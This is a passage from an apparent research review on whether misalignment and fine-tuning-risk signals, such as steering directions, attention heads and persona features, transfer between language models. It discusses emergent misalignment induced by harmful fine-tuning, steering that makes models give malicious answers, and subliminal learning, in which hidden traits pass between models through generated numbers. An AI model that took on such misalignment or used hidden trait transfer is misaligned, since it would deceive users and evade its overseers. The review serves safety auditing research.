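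In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025; not the Chen of the forecasting benchmark) trained the maps in both directions together, with a penalty when translating an activation to the other model and back didn't recover the original. To check the maps, they ran the first layers of one model, translated the activations and finished the computation in the other. Translating from Gemma 2B to 9B raised the error in predicting the next token by 39% compared with the 9B model alone. Translating from 9B to 2B raised it by only 8% compared with the 2B model alone. One might expect this difference, because the large model computes things that the small one doesn't.

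They then steered the models to answer in other languages. The table gives the percentage of 163 English prompts that Gemma 9B answered in the target language. Without steering, the percentage was at most 1%.

| Language | Gemma 9B's own vector | Vector translated from Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 |
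| Czech | 55 | 0 |
| French | 9 | 69 |
| Italian | 7 | 56 |

The German vector transfers almost perfectly, but the Greek vector hardly transfers at all. Gemma 2B's own Greek vector works well in Gemma 2B (85%), so both models have a good direction for Greek and the map fails to translate one into the other. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the models represent something differently.

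The languages that transferred well tended to be those more common in general web text, the kind of text used to fit the maps. Directions for malice or for compliance with harmful requests could also transfer poorly, because both are rare in such text. Adding some unlabeled harmful prompts and answers to the fitting data might help.

Gemma 9B's own vectors for French and Italian barely work, so the translated vectors look far better than the "ideal" they are supposed to match. Comparing a translated vector with the target model's own vector is of little use unless the target's vector works.

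Vectors for following instructions, such as using a required format, transferred less well. Chen, Merullo and colleagues suspect that the special tokens marking turns in a chat are the cause, because they fitted the maps on text without these tokens and computed the vectors at the end of the prompt. Several predictors of fine-tuning risk, including Zhang and colleagues' compliance score, also use activations from the end of the prompt. To translate those directions, it would probably be better to fit the map on text in the chat format.

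A map between models can be fitted on their unembeddings instead of their activations, as Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) did in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. A language model stores one unembedding vector per token and compares each with its final activation. The token with the largest dot product is the most likely to come next. Models in the same family share a tokenizer, so every token has an unembedding in each model. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens to fit a matrix that turns one model's unembeddings into the other's, then applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers.

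They transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, between Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and a vector for toxic language between GPT-2 models of different sizes. In most cases, the translated vectors had effects similar to those of the originals.

Their explanation is that each layer adds its output to the running activation, so pushing a middle layer's activation towards a token's unembedding partly carries through to the final layer and makes that token more likely. After an 8-billion-parameter Llama's vector for short-sightedness is translated into the 3-billion-parameter model, the tokens closest to it include "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". Part of what transfers may therefore be a preference for certain words, which is a shallower similarity between the models than a shared representation of the behaviour.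 The method also needs matching vocabularies, which the company's two models don't have.

### What an intervention adds

A projection can correlate with harmful behaviour without influencing it. For example, the projection may track response length, or whether the model has been fine-tuned at all. Researchers can test for influence by steering, which means changing the activation along only one direction. If the behaviour changes, something about the intervention affects it.

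However, the effect may not be specific to the direction. Suppose that subtracting a translated direction reduces the number of answers with some fault from 80 to 40. The target model may encode the fault along this direction, as the source model does, or any change of this size to the activations may disrupt whatever produces the fault. Subtracting a random vector of the same length can distinguish these explanations. If 78 answers are still faulty, the direction matters. If only 40 are, the original drop is consistent with both explanations and gives no reason to prefer the one in which the models share a feature.

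Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness measure needs this control less than some other outcomes do, because it can move either way and there is no particular reason to expect a random push to favour true answers. The results with the wrong rule support this, since vectors from Gemma had almost no effect, or a slightly negative one, at the same level of side effects as the correct vectors.

In a different experiment, on abstention, they steered the three models towards admitting that they didn't know an answer, and measured how many uncertain wrong answers turned into abstentions. In Qwen, the model's own direction converted 30% of these answers, and a random direction with the same side effect converted 9%. Translated directions were 30% to 79% as effective as the target model's own direction, depending on the pair. The random direction in Qwen was also about 30% as effective as Qwen's own, so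 the weakest of these transfers may have little to do with what the models share.

### Insecure code in four small models

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports the experiment closest to fine-tuning risk. Soligo and colleagues had already shown that a misalignment direction from one fine-tune of a Qwen model works in others, and Syed asked whether this extends to other model families.

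He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Ministral-3-3B on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA with the original weights compressed to 4 bits. He measured "code spillover", the number of answers to 115 prompts that contain code or refer to insecure programming. He counted these answers with a text-matching rule, which matched human labels on all 60 answers checked. Before fine-tuning, each model gave 4 such answers. Afterwards, Qwen gave 76, Llama 72, Ministral 50 and Gemma 43.

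For each model, the direction was the average last-layer activation at the end of the 115 prompts after fine-tuning, minus the same average before fine-tuning. Syed subtracted this direction from the fine-tuned model's activation at three strengths and kept the best result. To translate a direction, he fitted a ridge map between the original models and applied the steering rule.

He compared each successful direction with three controls of the same length: a random vector, a vector at right angles to the real one, and a real direction from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. A direction passed a control if the control produced less than half the reduction that the direction did.

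| Direction from | Steered model | Answers with code | Reduction | Random | Right angle | Wrong layer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 70 to 32 | 38 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Llama | Llama | 83 to 32 | 51 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ministral | Ministral | 55 to 17 | 38 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gemma | Gemma | 49 to 28 | 21 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Qwen | Llama | 79 to 33 | 46 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
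| Gemma | Qwen | 70 to 27 | 43 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Qwen | Ministral | 55 to 30 | 25 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Gemma | Llama | 79 to 56 | 23 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemma | Ministral | 55 to 35 | 20 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Ministral | Llama | 82 to 69 | 13 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The starting counts differ from those above because Syed generated the answers again for the steering tests.)

Within a model, the directions are specific in three of the four cases. Gemma's direction is borderline, since it failed against one random vector and passed against three others. Steering with each model's own direction also reduced the number of answers containing code on 12 new prompts, for example from 9 to 3 in Qwen.

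The direction translated from Qwen removed nearly as much code from Llama's answers as Llama's own direction did. But this pair and the five other successful pairs all failed the random control, and four of the six failed all three controls. In the remaining six pairs, the translated direction removed code from at most one answer.

This result is evidence that steering these models strongly enough stops them writing code, though without the controls it would have looked like good evidence that models from different families share a misalignment direction. Syed draws a similar conclusion, describing the translated directions as influential but not specific.

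The models may still share something despite this failure. A control fails if a random vector achieves at least half of the real reduction, and Syed reports only whether the translated directions passed or failed. A random vector that removed 25 answers from Llama and one that removed 50 would both count as failures for the Qwen direction, but in the first case the choice of direction could still have a real effect. The map may also have failed to connect two directions that do correspond, as happened with Greek.

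In Qwen, random control vectors with the length of Qwen's own direction removed at most 2 answers. Random vectors with the length of the translated Gemma direction must have removed at least 22 for the test to count as a failure. The model, layer and outcome are the same, so the most likely explanation is that the translated vector was much longer. If so, scaling it down to the length of Qwen's own direction would make the test fairer and might show whether any specific effect remains.

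### Strong donors and easy receivers

Syed describes the models as donors and receivers of directions. Gemma's direction worked in all three other models, although Gemma showed the least spillover. Qwen's worked in two, Ministral's in one and Llama's in none. The directions from all three other models worked in Llama, but none worked in Gemma. Syed suggests using Gemma or Qwen as the reference model for auditing others.

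This advice depends on the pattern reflecting the content of the directions. Since random vectors did comparable damage, the pattern may instead reflect which translated vectors were longest and which models are easiest to disturb. Llama's own direction removed the most answers (51) and Gemma's the fewest (21), which fits Llama being easier to disturb than Gemma.

Syed also tested the translated directions as probes for distinguishing the fine-tuned target from the original. In 11 of the 12 pairs, accuracy was between 72% and 93%, compared with 50% for guessing, and he concludes that it is feasible to screen unknown models with a direction from another family. However, he mistakenly translated these probes with the rule for steering vectors, which made probes nearly useless in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments whenever Gemma was the target. Gemma was also a problem in Syed's tests, where translating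 into it gave accuracies of 23%, 90% and 93%, with 95% intervals that run from 20% or less up to 97%.

Reading accuracy also did not predict whether steering would work. The pair with the highest accuracy, Llama to Gemma, had no steering effect, while Qwen to Llama had the largest effect with only 77% accuracy.

### The secure-code control

Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code with the same settings to check that his directions detect more than the fact of fine-tuning. The resulting direction separated the two models with 50.0% accuracy and an effect size of 0.0, compared with 99.6% and 95.5 for insecure code. He concludes that the insecure-code direction reflects the content of the training data rather than the training procedure, and he recommends this control to other researchers.

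The control is a good idea, but its result is suspicious. If v is the difference between two averages, the distance between those averages along v is the length of v, which is zero only if v is zero. An effect size of 0.0 therefore implies that a full fine-tuning run left Qwen's activations practically unchanged. In Nghiem and colleagues' extreme-sports experiment, training on safe answers changed the activations of every model. A technical fault, such as the secure-code weights failing to load, could explain the result, so the control is worth repeating before relying on it.

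Syed ran it only on Qwen, and not for translated directions. The company therefore couldn't tell whether a probe from another family was detecting insecure code or just fine-tuning. The 99.6% figure has the same weakness, because it counts every activation of the fine-tuned model as misaligned, even if the answer contained no code.

### Too few prompts and a narrow outcome

The maps are probably the weakest part of the experiment. Syed appears to have fitted them on the same 115 prompts he used for everything else. An activation in Gemma 2B has 2,304 numbers, so each regression had 20 times as many unknowns as data points. Such a map can fit the prompts it was fitted on almost perfectly even if the models are unrelated.

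The map also ignores most of the source's activation space. A ridge map without an offset responds only to the part of a direction that lies in the span of the source activations used to fit it. Here those activations come from 115 prompts, so they span at most 115 dimensions. For a randomly oriented direction in Gemma 2B, about 95% of the squared length lies outside that span. The output is similarly limited, because every translated vector is a weighted sum of the target's activations on the same prompts. This could make the translated vectors quite disruptive, regardless of what information about misalignment the source model contains.

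Syed's result may therefore differ from Sadeghi and Becker's largely because of the maps. Sadeghi and Becker used over 100 times as many texts and found directions that transfer between families. Syed's result is good evidence that a reduction in bad behaviour shouldn't be trusted without controls, but only weak evidence that misalignment directions can't be translated.

The outcome also differs from fine-tuning risk. A model that answers a question about friendship with a Python function is malfunctioning but not malicious, and the usual EM protocol discards answers that consist of unrelated code. Fifteen of the 115 prompts belong to a category labelled "coding", where code may be appropriate. These small models may not have been misaligned in the usual sense, since in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* insecure code produced consistent EM only in two much larger models.

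Finally, removing a behaviour is different from predicting it. When Syed added the directions to the original models, code spillover rose from 4 to 14 answers in Qwen and didn't change in the other three. A direction that suppresses a behaviour after fine-tuning therefore may not be enough to produce it beforehand, which is what a method like MDF relies on. (He changed only the activation at the end of the prompt, so a push at every token might have done more.)

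A better experiment would fit the maps on tens of thousands of texts, including some in chat format, and scale each translated vector to the length of the target model's own direction. It would measure harmful answers instead of code, and compare the translated vector with many random ones. With 19 random vectors, a translated vector that is no better than random has a 5% chance of ranking first.

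## Whether the shared signals come from a common representation

A predictor can work in several models that have little in common internally. The compliance filter ranked data well in three models, but Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its direction for each one. Scores from one model helped filter data for another, though visible features of the text may explain part of that. The company needs to know why a signal recurs, because the reason affects whether to expect it in a 70-billion-parameter model from an untested family.

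### Four explanations

One explanation for the shared signals is that the models learned from similar text. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code. If a regularity in that text helps predict the next word, training pushes every good model to represent it, perhaps in a similar way.

Common ancestry could also explain the shared signals. Fine-tunes of one base model start from the same weights, and models in the same family often share training data and methods. Developers also train many models on text that other models wrote, which can pass on traits.

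A third possibility is that the shared signals come from shared methods of measurement. Researchers tend to use the same prompts to extract directions, the same few harmful datasets and the same judges, so two models may look alike because they were tested in the same way. This could explain the common drift axis of the seven-trait monitor, since Nghiem and colleagues extracted the traits from the same texts in every model.

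Finally, any strong disturbance may have similar effects in every model. This explanation applies to experiments that change activations, such as Syed's, where random vectors often did about as well as translated directions.

| Explanation | In an unrelated model | With new prompts and judges | With a random change of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text | Effect persists | Effect persists | Effect disappears |
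| Common ancestry | Effect weakens | Effect persists | Effect disappears |
| Common measurement | Effect persists | Effect weakens | Effect disappears |
| General disturbance | Effect persists | Effect persists | Effect persists |

Several of these can be true at once, and most experiments test only one column of the table.

### Convergence through similar text

Huh and colleagues proposed the best-known version of the similar-text explanation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, in 2024. They hypothesized that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from text and another from images.

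The evidence comes from scores that compare how the same inputs are arranged in two models' representations. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Mutual nearest neighbours finds each input's k closest neighbours in both models and counts how many the two lists share. Neither score requires the models' axes to match.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of these scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For CKA, the score expected by chance grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of coordinates and n is the number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Model size affects the neighbour score much less. By chance, two unrelated models share k/(n − 1) of their k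 nearest neighbours, which is about 1% for k = 10 and n = 1,024, however wide the models are.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that they no longer correspond to those of the other, recompute the score many times and take the 95th percentile, τ. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.4 with τ = 0.25, and a large pair scores 0.6 with τ = 0.5. Both have a calibrated score of 0.2, so the apparent convergence is entirely due to size.

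They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they then found no systematic increase with scale. The neighbour score's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

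This matters for directions because answers can have the same neighbours in two models whose geometry is very different. For example, a series of answers might lie along a straight line from refusal to full compliance in one model, and in the same order around three quarters of a circle in another. Each answer can have the same neighbours in both models, but no single direction in the second model puts them all in the right order.

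Two other papers complicate the contrast between local and global agreement. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only a very weak trend with CKA, even between models of the same kind. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the neighbour and global scores differ in both scale and what they compare, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

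The critique is weaker when applied to predictors of fine-tuning risk. Gröger and colleagues compared text with images and video, while the company wants to compare two language models. They also tested whether models become more similar as they become more capable, but models can be similar even if that trend doesn't hold. Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between language models and tested them on neutral text they had not used for fitting. The maps explained about half or more of the variation in that text. Because the text was new, large models could not have achieved this by chance.

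There is decent evidence that language models from different families share some linear structure. That evidence doesn't establish that the shared structure includes fine-tuning risk. The same maps did worse on texts about truthfulness and sentiment, and two models could be similar overall but represent a rare concept such as malice differently.

### One misalignment direction in several fine-tunes

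The clearest case of a shared direction for misalignment comes from fine-tunes of a single base model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. They then subtracted the fine-tuned model's average activation in aligned answers from its average in misaligned ones. Adding this difference to the original chat model's activations at a middle layer caused it to give misaligned answers up to 50% of the time.

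They also tried removing a direction from the activations, which researchers call ablation. With v as the unit direction, each activation h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The direction v came from a small fine-tune with nine rank-1 LoRA adapters trained on the medical data. Ablating v reduced that model's misalignment from 11.25% to 1%. Ablating the same direction in a much larger fine-tune, with 336 rank-32 adapters trained on reckless sports advice, reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. Ablating v therefore reduces misalignment across different datasets and amounts of trainable weight.

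Soligo and colleagues compared this with ablating a random vector, but that control is weaker than it seems because ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along the ablated direction. Qwen2.5-14B's activations have 5,120 coordinates, so a random direction accounts for an average of 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length, and removing it changes almost nothing. A direction built from the model's own activations can account for much more. A fairer control would ablate an unrelated direction that accounts for the same share as the direction being tested. The steering result is better evidence against general disturbance, since steering in a random direction would be more likely to produce garbled text than coherent malicious text.

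The evidence was less clear when the researchers induced misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activation. The cosine between that vector and the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04. This is little more than chance, since two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in magnitude.

Soligo and colleagues offer two explanations and find some support for both. The vectors may share a small relevant part, with the rest mostly noise. Removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's vector reduced misalignment by 30%, so the shared part explains some of the effect but not most of it. The vectors may also differ where they are added to the model but have similar effects in later layers. The changes they caused there had a cosine similarity of up to 0.42, well above that for random vectors.

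A high cosine can also be misleading, because two directions that have one can still affect the model differently. The researchers built separate directions for gender, medicine and money, each from only the aligned and misaligned answers on that topic. These had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general direction, but steering along the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist.

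Common ancestry is enough to explain the transfer, because every fine-tune started from the same weights. The result doesn't show whether another model family trained on similar text would have developed the same direction. It also doesn't rule out common measurement, since the researchers used the same evaluation questions for each model. Distinguishing these explanations would require translating the direction into misaligned models from other families and testing it on new questions. Syed ran a similar experiment, but his maps between models were too poor for its failure to be conclusive.

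### The same attention heads

Models could have similar activations and still produce them in different ways. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, an October 2026 study by Haseeb and Tahir, looked for the responsible attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The study used three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice.

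For each fine-tune, they built a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 towards the direction. They ranked 368 heads by this effect and measured overlap by counting how many of the five highest-ranked heads the models had in common.

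All three models shared three of their top five heads, far more than chance would produce. All the top heads lie within six layers, which contain 96 heads in total. If each model's top five were chosen at random from these 96, the expected number common to all three would be about 0.01.

The heads also affect behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with the original model's versions, and compared the effect with that of replacing random heads from the same layers.

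| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers (%) | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The random replacements had little effect in two models, which is good evidence against general disturbance as the explanation. The medical result is less clear, because the 95% interval for its difference from random heads runs from 2 to 20 percentage points. All these rates come from only nine prompts, each answered 16 times.

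Finally, the researchers transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes. They measured how much more probable a model found a misaligned answer than an aligned one, and what share of the heads' original effect the transplant restored:

(score with transplant − score with original heads) / (score with own heads − score with original heads)

The average was 0.59 when heads from the medical model were transplanted into the finance model and between 0.83 and 1.19 for the other five pairs. A value of 1 means that the transplanted heads had as much effect as the model's own. The study therefore concludes that these models share some of the heads that contribute to misalignment and that the heads are partly interchangeable.

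However, the setup favours overlap in several ways. All the answer pairs came from the medical model, so the three directions probably resemble each other partly because they are based on the same texts. All the training runs used the same random seed, so their adapters may have started from the same values. Qwen2.5-3B may also have a few heads that respond to almost any fine-tuning.

Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on good medical advice, and used it mainly to check that replacing the medical model's heads had little effect on a harmless one. Ranking the fourth model's own heads would be more informative. If the same three ranked highest, they would be heads that fine-tuning changes easily, whatever the data. New seeds and answer pairs from each model would test the other two concerns. None of these tests could identify the corresponding heads in Llama, because the first head in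 layer 21 of one architecture has no particular relation to the head in the same position in another.

### Persona features and their descriptions

To compare models from different families, researchers have looked for features with recognisable meanings. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who found emergent misalignment in models without safety training, trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations.

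"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields and recording which features became more active on 44 test prompts. The researchers picked 1,000 candidates, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of the ten, the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. It also separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and its activation sometimes rose before sampled answers showed any misalignment.

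The GPT-4o fine-tunes share features in the strict sense, because every fine-tune used the same autoencoder and feature number 10 is the same direction in each. But a shared starting model explains this match, as it does for Soligo and colleagues' direction.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice about medicine, law and security, and separately on good advice about the same subjects. Comparing the two versions removes changes that come from the subject or from fine-tuning in general.

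The same kinds of features became more active in all four models, namely those for requests to bypass a model's restrictions, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases in each model had no obvious connection to alignment.

Vetter and colleagues matched descriptions of features across model families, since each model had its own autoencoder and the features had no common numbering. They read short explanations of the features, many of them written by language models, and gave priority to themes that earlier studies had reported. If someone looks through 200 features for jailbreaks and sarcasm, similar lists from four models are not very surprising.

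(They did find some of the same features as an earlier partial replication on Llama and Qwen, including three of their four Llama features that induced misalignment. Both studies used the same autoencoders for these models, so this is a true match. It shows that the finding is reproducible within each model, but it has no bearing on whether Llama's features correspond to Qwen's.)

The features have specific effects within each model. About a fifth of the candidates induced misalignment when used for steering, and one raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 62%. The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same lists of 200. The highest misalignment rate reached without too much incoherence averaged 0.2% or less for random features, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones, so general disturbance can't explain the result. Syed's experiment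 removed a behaviour, which many kinds of damage can do, whereas steering with these features produced one.

One could match features across model families numerically by running two models on the same 100,000 documents and recording how strongly each feature responds to each document. Features that represent the same thing should respond to the same documents, even if the two models' activations have different axes. If the closest match to Gemma's jailbreak feature among Llama's 131,000 features were the one that also induces misalignment in Llama, the evidence would no longer depend on descriptions of the features. One would still need to exclude features that respond only to particular words.

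### Where the features might come from

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most activate the harmful features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and what they call "harmful agency". Since such stories are common in any large collection of web text, the finding fits the similar-text explanation.

The next experiment fits a common representation less well. Fine-tuning on human-written documents selected using one model's features did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. When a language model rewrote the same content as instructions and responses, fine-tuning on the result changed behaviour, even in other models. Either the question-and-answer format is necessary, or something in the phrasing of model-written text is. The second possibility would be a form of common ancestry, because many developers train on text from the same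 few models.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that phrasing may not be essential. They produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score that rewards inaccurate ones. A score contains far less information than a written example, which suggests that training activates something the model already has. A direct test would compare answers written by people with answers written by a model, keeping the questions, format and content the same.

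Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied when these directions first appear. They extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) at each of 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. To do this, they had the model continue stories about a character with or without the trait.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text. The earliest directions have a cosine of about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, which is low but far above chance. They still steered the finished chat model, though later directions generally worked better. Training on human or automated preferences weakened the evil and sycophantic directions without removing them.

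So a predictor can look for such traits before harmful fine-tuning begins. Common ancestry still explains why an early direction works in the finished model, since the early and finished models come from the same training run. But the traits must come from the general text, because the model had not yet been trained on anything else, and other models are trained on similar text.

The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, which has a different tokenizer and data mix. Most of the findings held, except that evil directions extracted before Apertus had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model. Because the researchers built new directions for Apertus with the same method, the replication shows that both models have directions for these traits, but not that the directions correspond.

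Translating OLMo's evil direction into Apertus at several stages of training could test whether similar training text causes the models to converge. If it does, the translated direction should work better as both models are trained on more text. The test would also need to translate unrelated directions for comparison, because the maps between the models might improve for all directions.

### Personality geometry after harmful fine-tuning

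In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped directions for the Big Five personality traits, the "Dark Triad" (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism) and traits such as evil and sycophancy. The arrangement of these directions was highly stable between aligned models and their misaligned fine-tunes. Directions extracted from a chat model before harmful fine-tuning could also control misalignment afterwards without adjustment.

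This stability is encouraging for a company that monitors its own model, because directions measured before fine-tuning should stay valid during it. It provides little evidence about other model families, because a fine-tune starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so a stable arrangement would be expected.

One result also shows that a direction's name may reveal little about its effect. Ablating the "evil" direction raised misalignment above 40%, and amplifying it reduced misalignment below 3%. By contrast, Soligo and colleagues found that ablating their misalignment direction made models safer. The two directions might separate different things, or the evil direction might help the model tell good conduct from bad.

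Comparing the angles between trait directions could be useful across model families, because these angles don't depend on a model's axes. With 20 traits, each model has 190 cosines, one for each pair, and researchers could correlate these between Llama and Qwen without fitting a map between the models. The main concern would be that the correlation comes from using the same prompts in both models. If the prompts for "evil" and "rude" share many words, the two directions will be close in every model. Researchers should therefore extract the traits with different prompts in each model, and check how much the cosines change when they use different prompts in the same model.

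### Risks that depend on the individual model

The same dataset can affect different models very differently, which suggests that similar text is not the whole explanation. The best-known example is subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers began to prefer owls. A misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment in the same way. They reported that this worked only when teacher and student had the same base model, though Nature Asia's summary (2026) of the later version in *Nature* says "mainly" instead of "only".

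There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let θ be the shared starting weights and let the teacher have weights θ + Δ, where Δ is small. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output changes with the weights. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ is

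Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. With different starting weights, the difference in outputs no longer has this form and the guarantee is lost.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are required because nothing in ordinary text connects tigers with particular numbers. Any connection is an accident of the teacher's weights, so only a student with similar weights can recover it.

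The most thorough test suggests that this claim is too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models to vary the starting weights and the training text separately. They trained thousands of student models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal, then counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

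| Teacher and student | Students above every control (%) | Median gain among these (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same start, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different start, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| Same start, different text | 37 | 2.1 |
| Different start, same text | 48 | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37 | 2.5 |
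| Pythia with 160M and 410M parameters | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

Every kind of pair showed more transfer than chance would explain, even across families, so shared starting weights are not necessary. But the effect was much stronger within one model. In Pythia, reading the same text in a different order was enough to reduce the median gain from 35 points to 6. (The medians leave out the students that did not beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect.)

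These results suggest that the shared signals come mostly from common ancestry, and to a lesser extent from something that unrelated models share. In OLMo, sharing the text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights, which gives some support to the similar-text explanation. General disturbance is an unlikely explanation because the controls were also trained on numbers, but these came from models without the preference.

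Part of the signal that transfers between models may be simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. Within a single Pythia model, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so the order of the numbers was often unimportant. In OLMo, it preserved only 5% to 36%. Unrelated models might learn a frequency pattern more easily than a complex sequence, but the researchers ran this test only within models.

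They also trained students on the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities for ordinary text, a common way to make a small model imitate a large one. Students built from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage, and the preference passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the signal was less hidden, because the list includes the probability of the word "bear". In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names eliminated nearly all the transfer from the 160-million to the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model.

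Models varied in how well they worked as teachers and as students. Across checkpoints of the same Pythia model, the product of a teacher factor and a student factor, corrected for how close the checkpoints were, explained about 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. If something similar holds for other fine-tuning risks, a few test runs could show how receptive a target model is. So far the evidence covers only favourite animals, trees and colours, in mostly very small models.

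It therefore matters who wrote the company's 10,000 answers. If people wrote them, subliminal learning isn't a concern. If a chatbot drafted them, the risk is greatest when the chatbot and the target share a base model. Scoring the data with an unrelated 8-billion-parameter model could easily fail to reveal that risk, and so could reading the data. Scoring with a small model from the target's family might help, but probably not much, given the weak transfer between the two sizes of Pythia.

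### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could also use Tang and colleagues' design to settle much of the argument about directions. They would take pairs of models that share starting weights, training text, both or neither, and fine-tune each model on the same harmful data. They would then build a direction in one model of each pair, translate it to the other model with a map fitted on a large amount of neutral text, and use it to predict which datasets make that other model less safe.

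If similar text is the cause, the translated direction should work about equally well for every pair of models with the same text. If ancestry is the cause, it should work much better for pairs with the same starting weights. The researchers would test for common measurement by using different prompts and judges for the two models, and for general disturbance by steering with the translated direction and adding random-vector controls like Syed's.

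The models would need to be larger than most of those Tang and colleagues used, since a 160-million-parameter model can barely hold a conversation. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo models might be large enough if they were first trained to follow instructions, because others have produced emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Comparing models trained on different text could also separate two kinds of inheritance. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020 and contains little text written by chatbots. If directions transfer between models trained on such text, data from a common teacher can't explain much of the transfer. If they transfer only between models trained on recent web text, inherited data becomes the more likely explanation.
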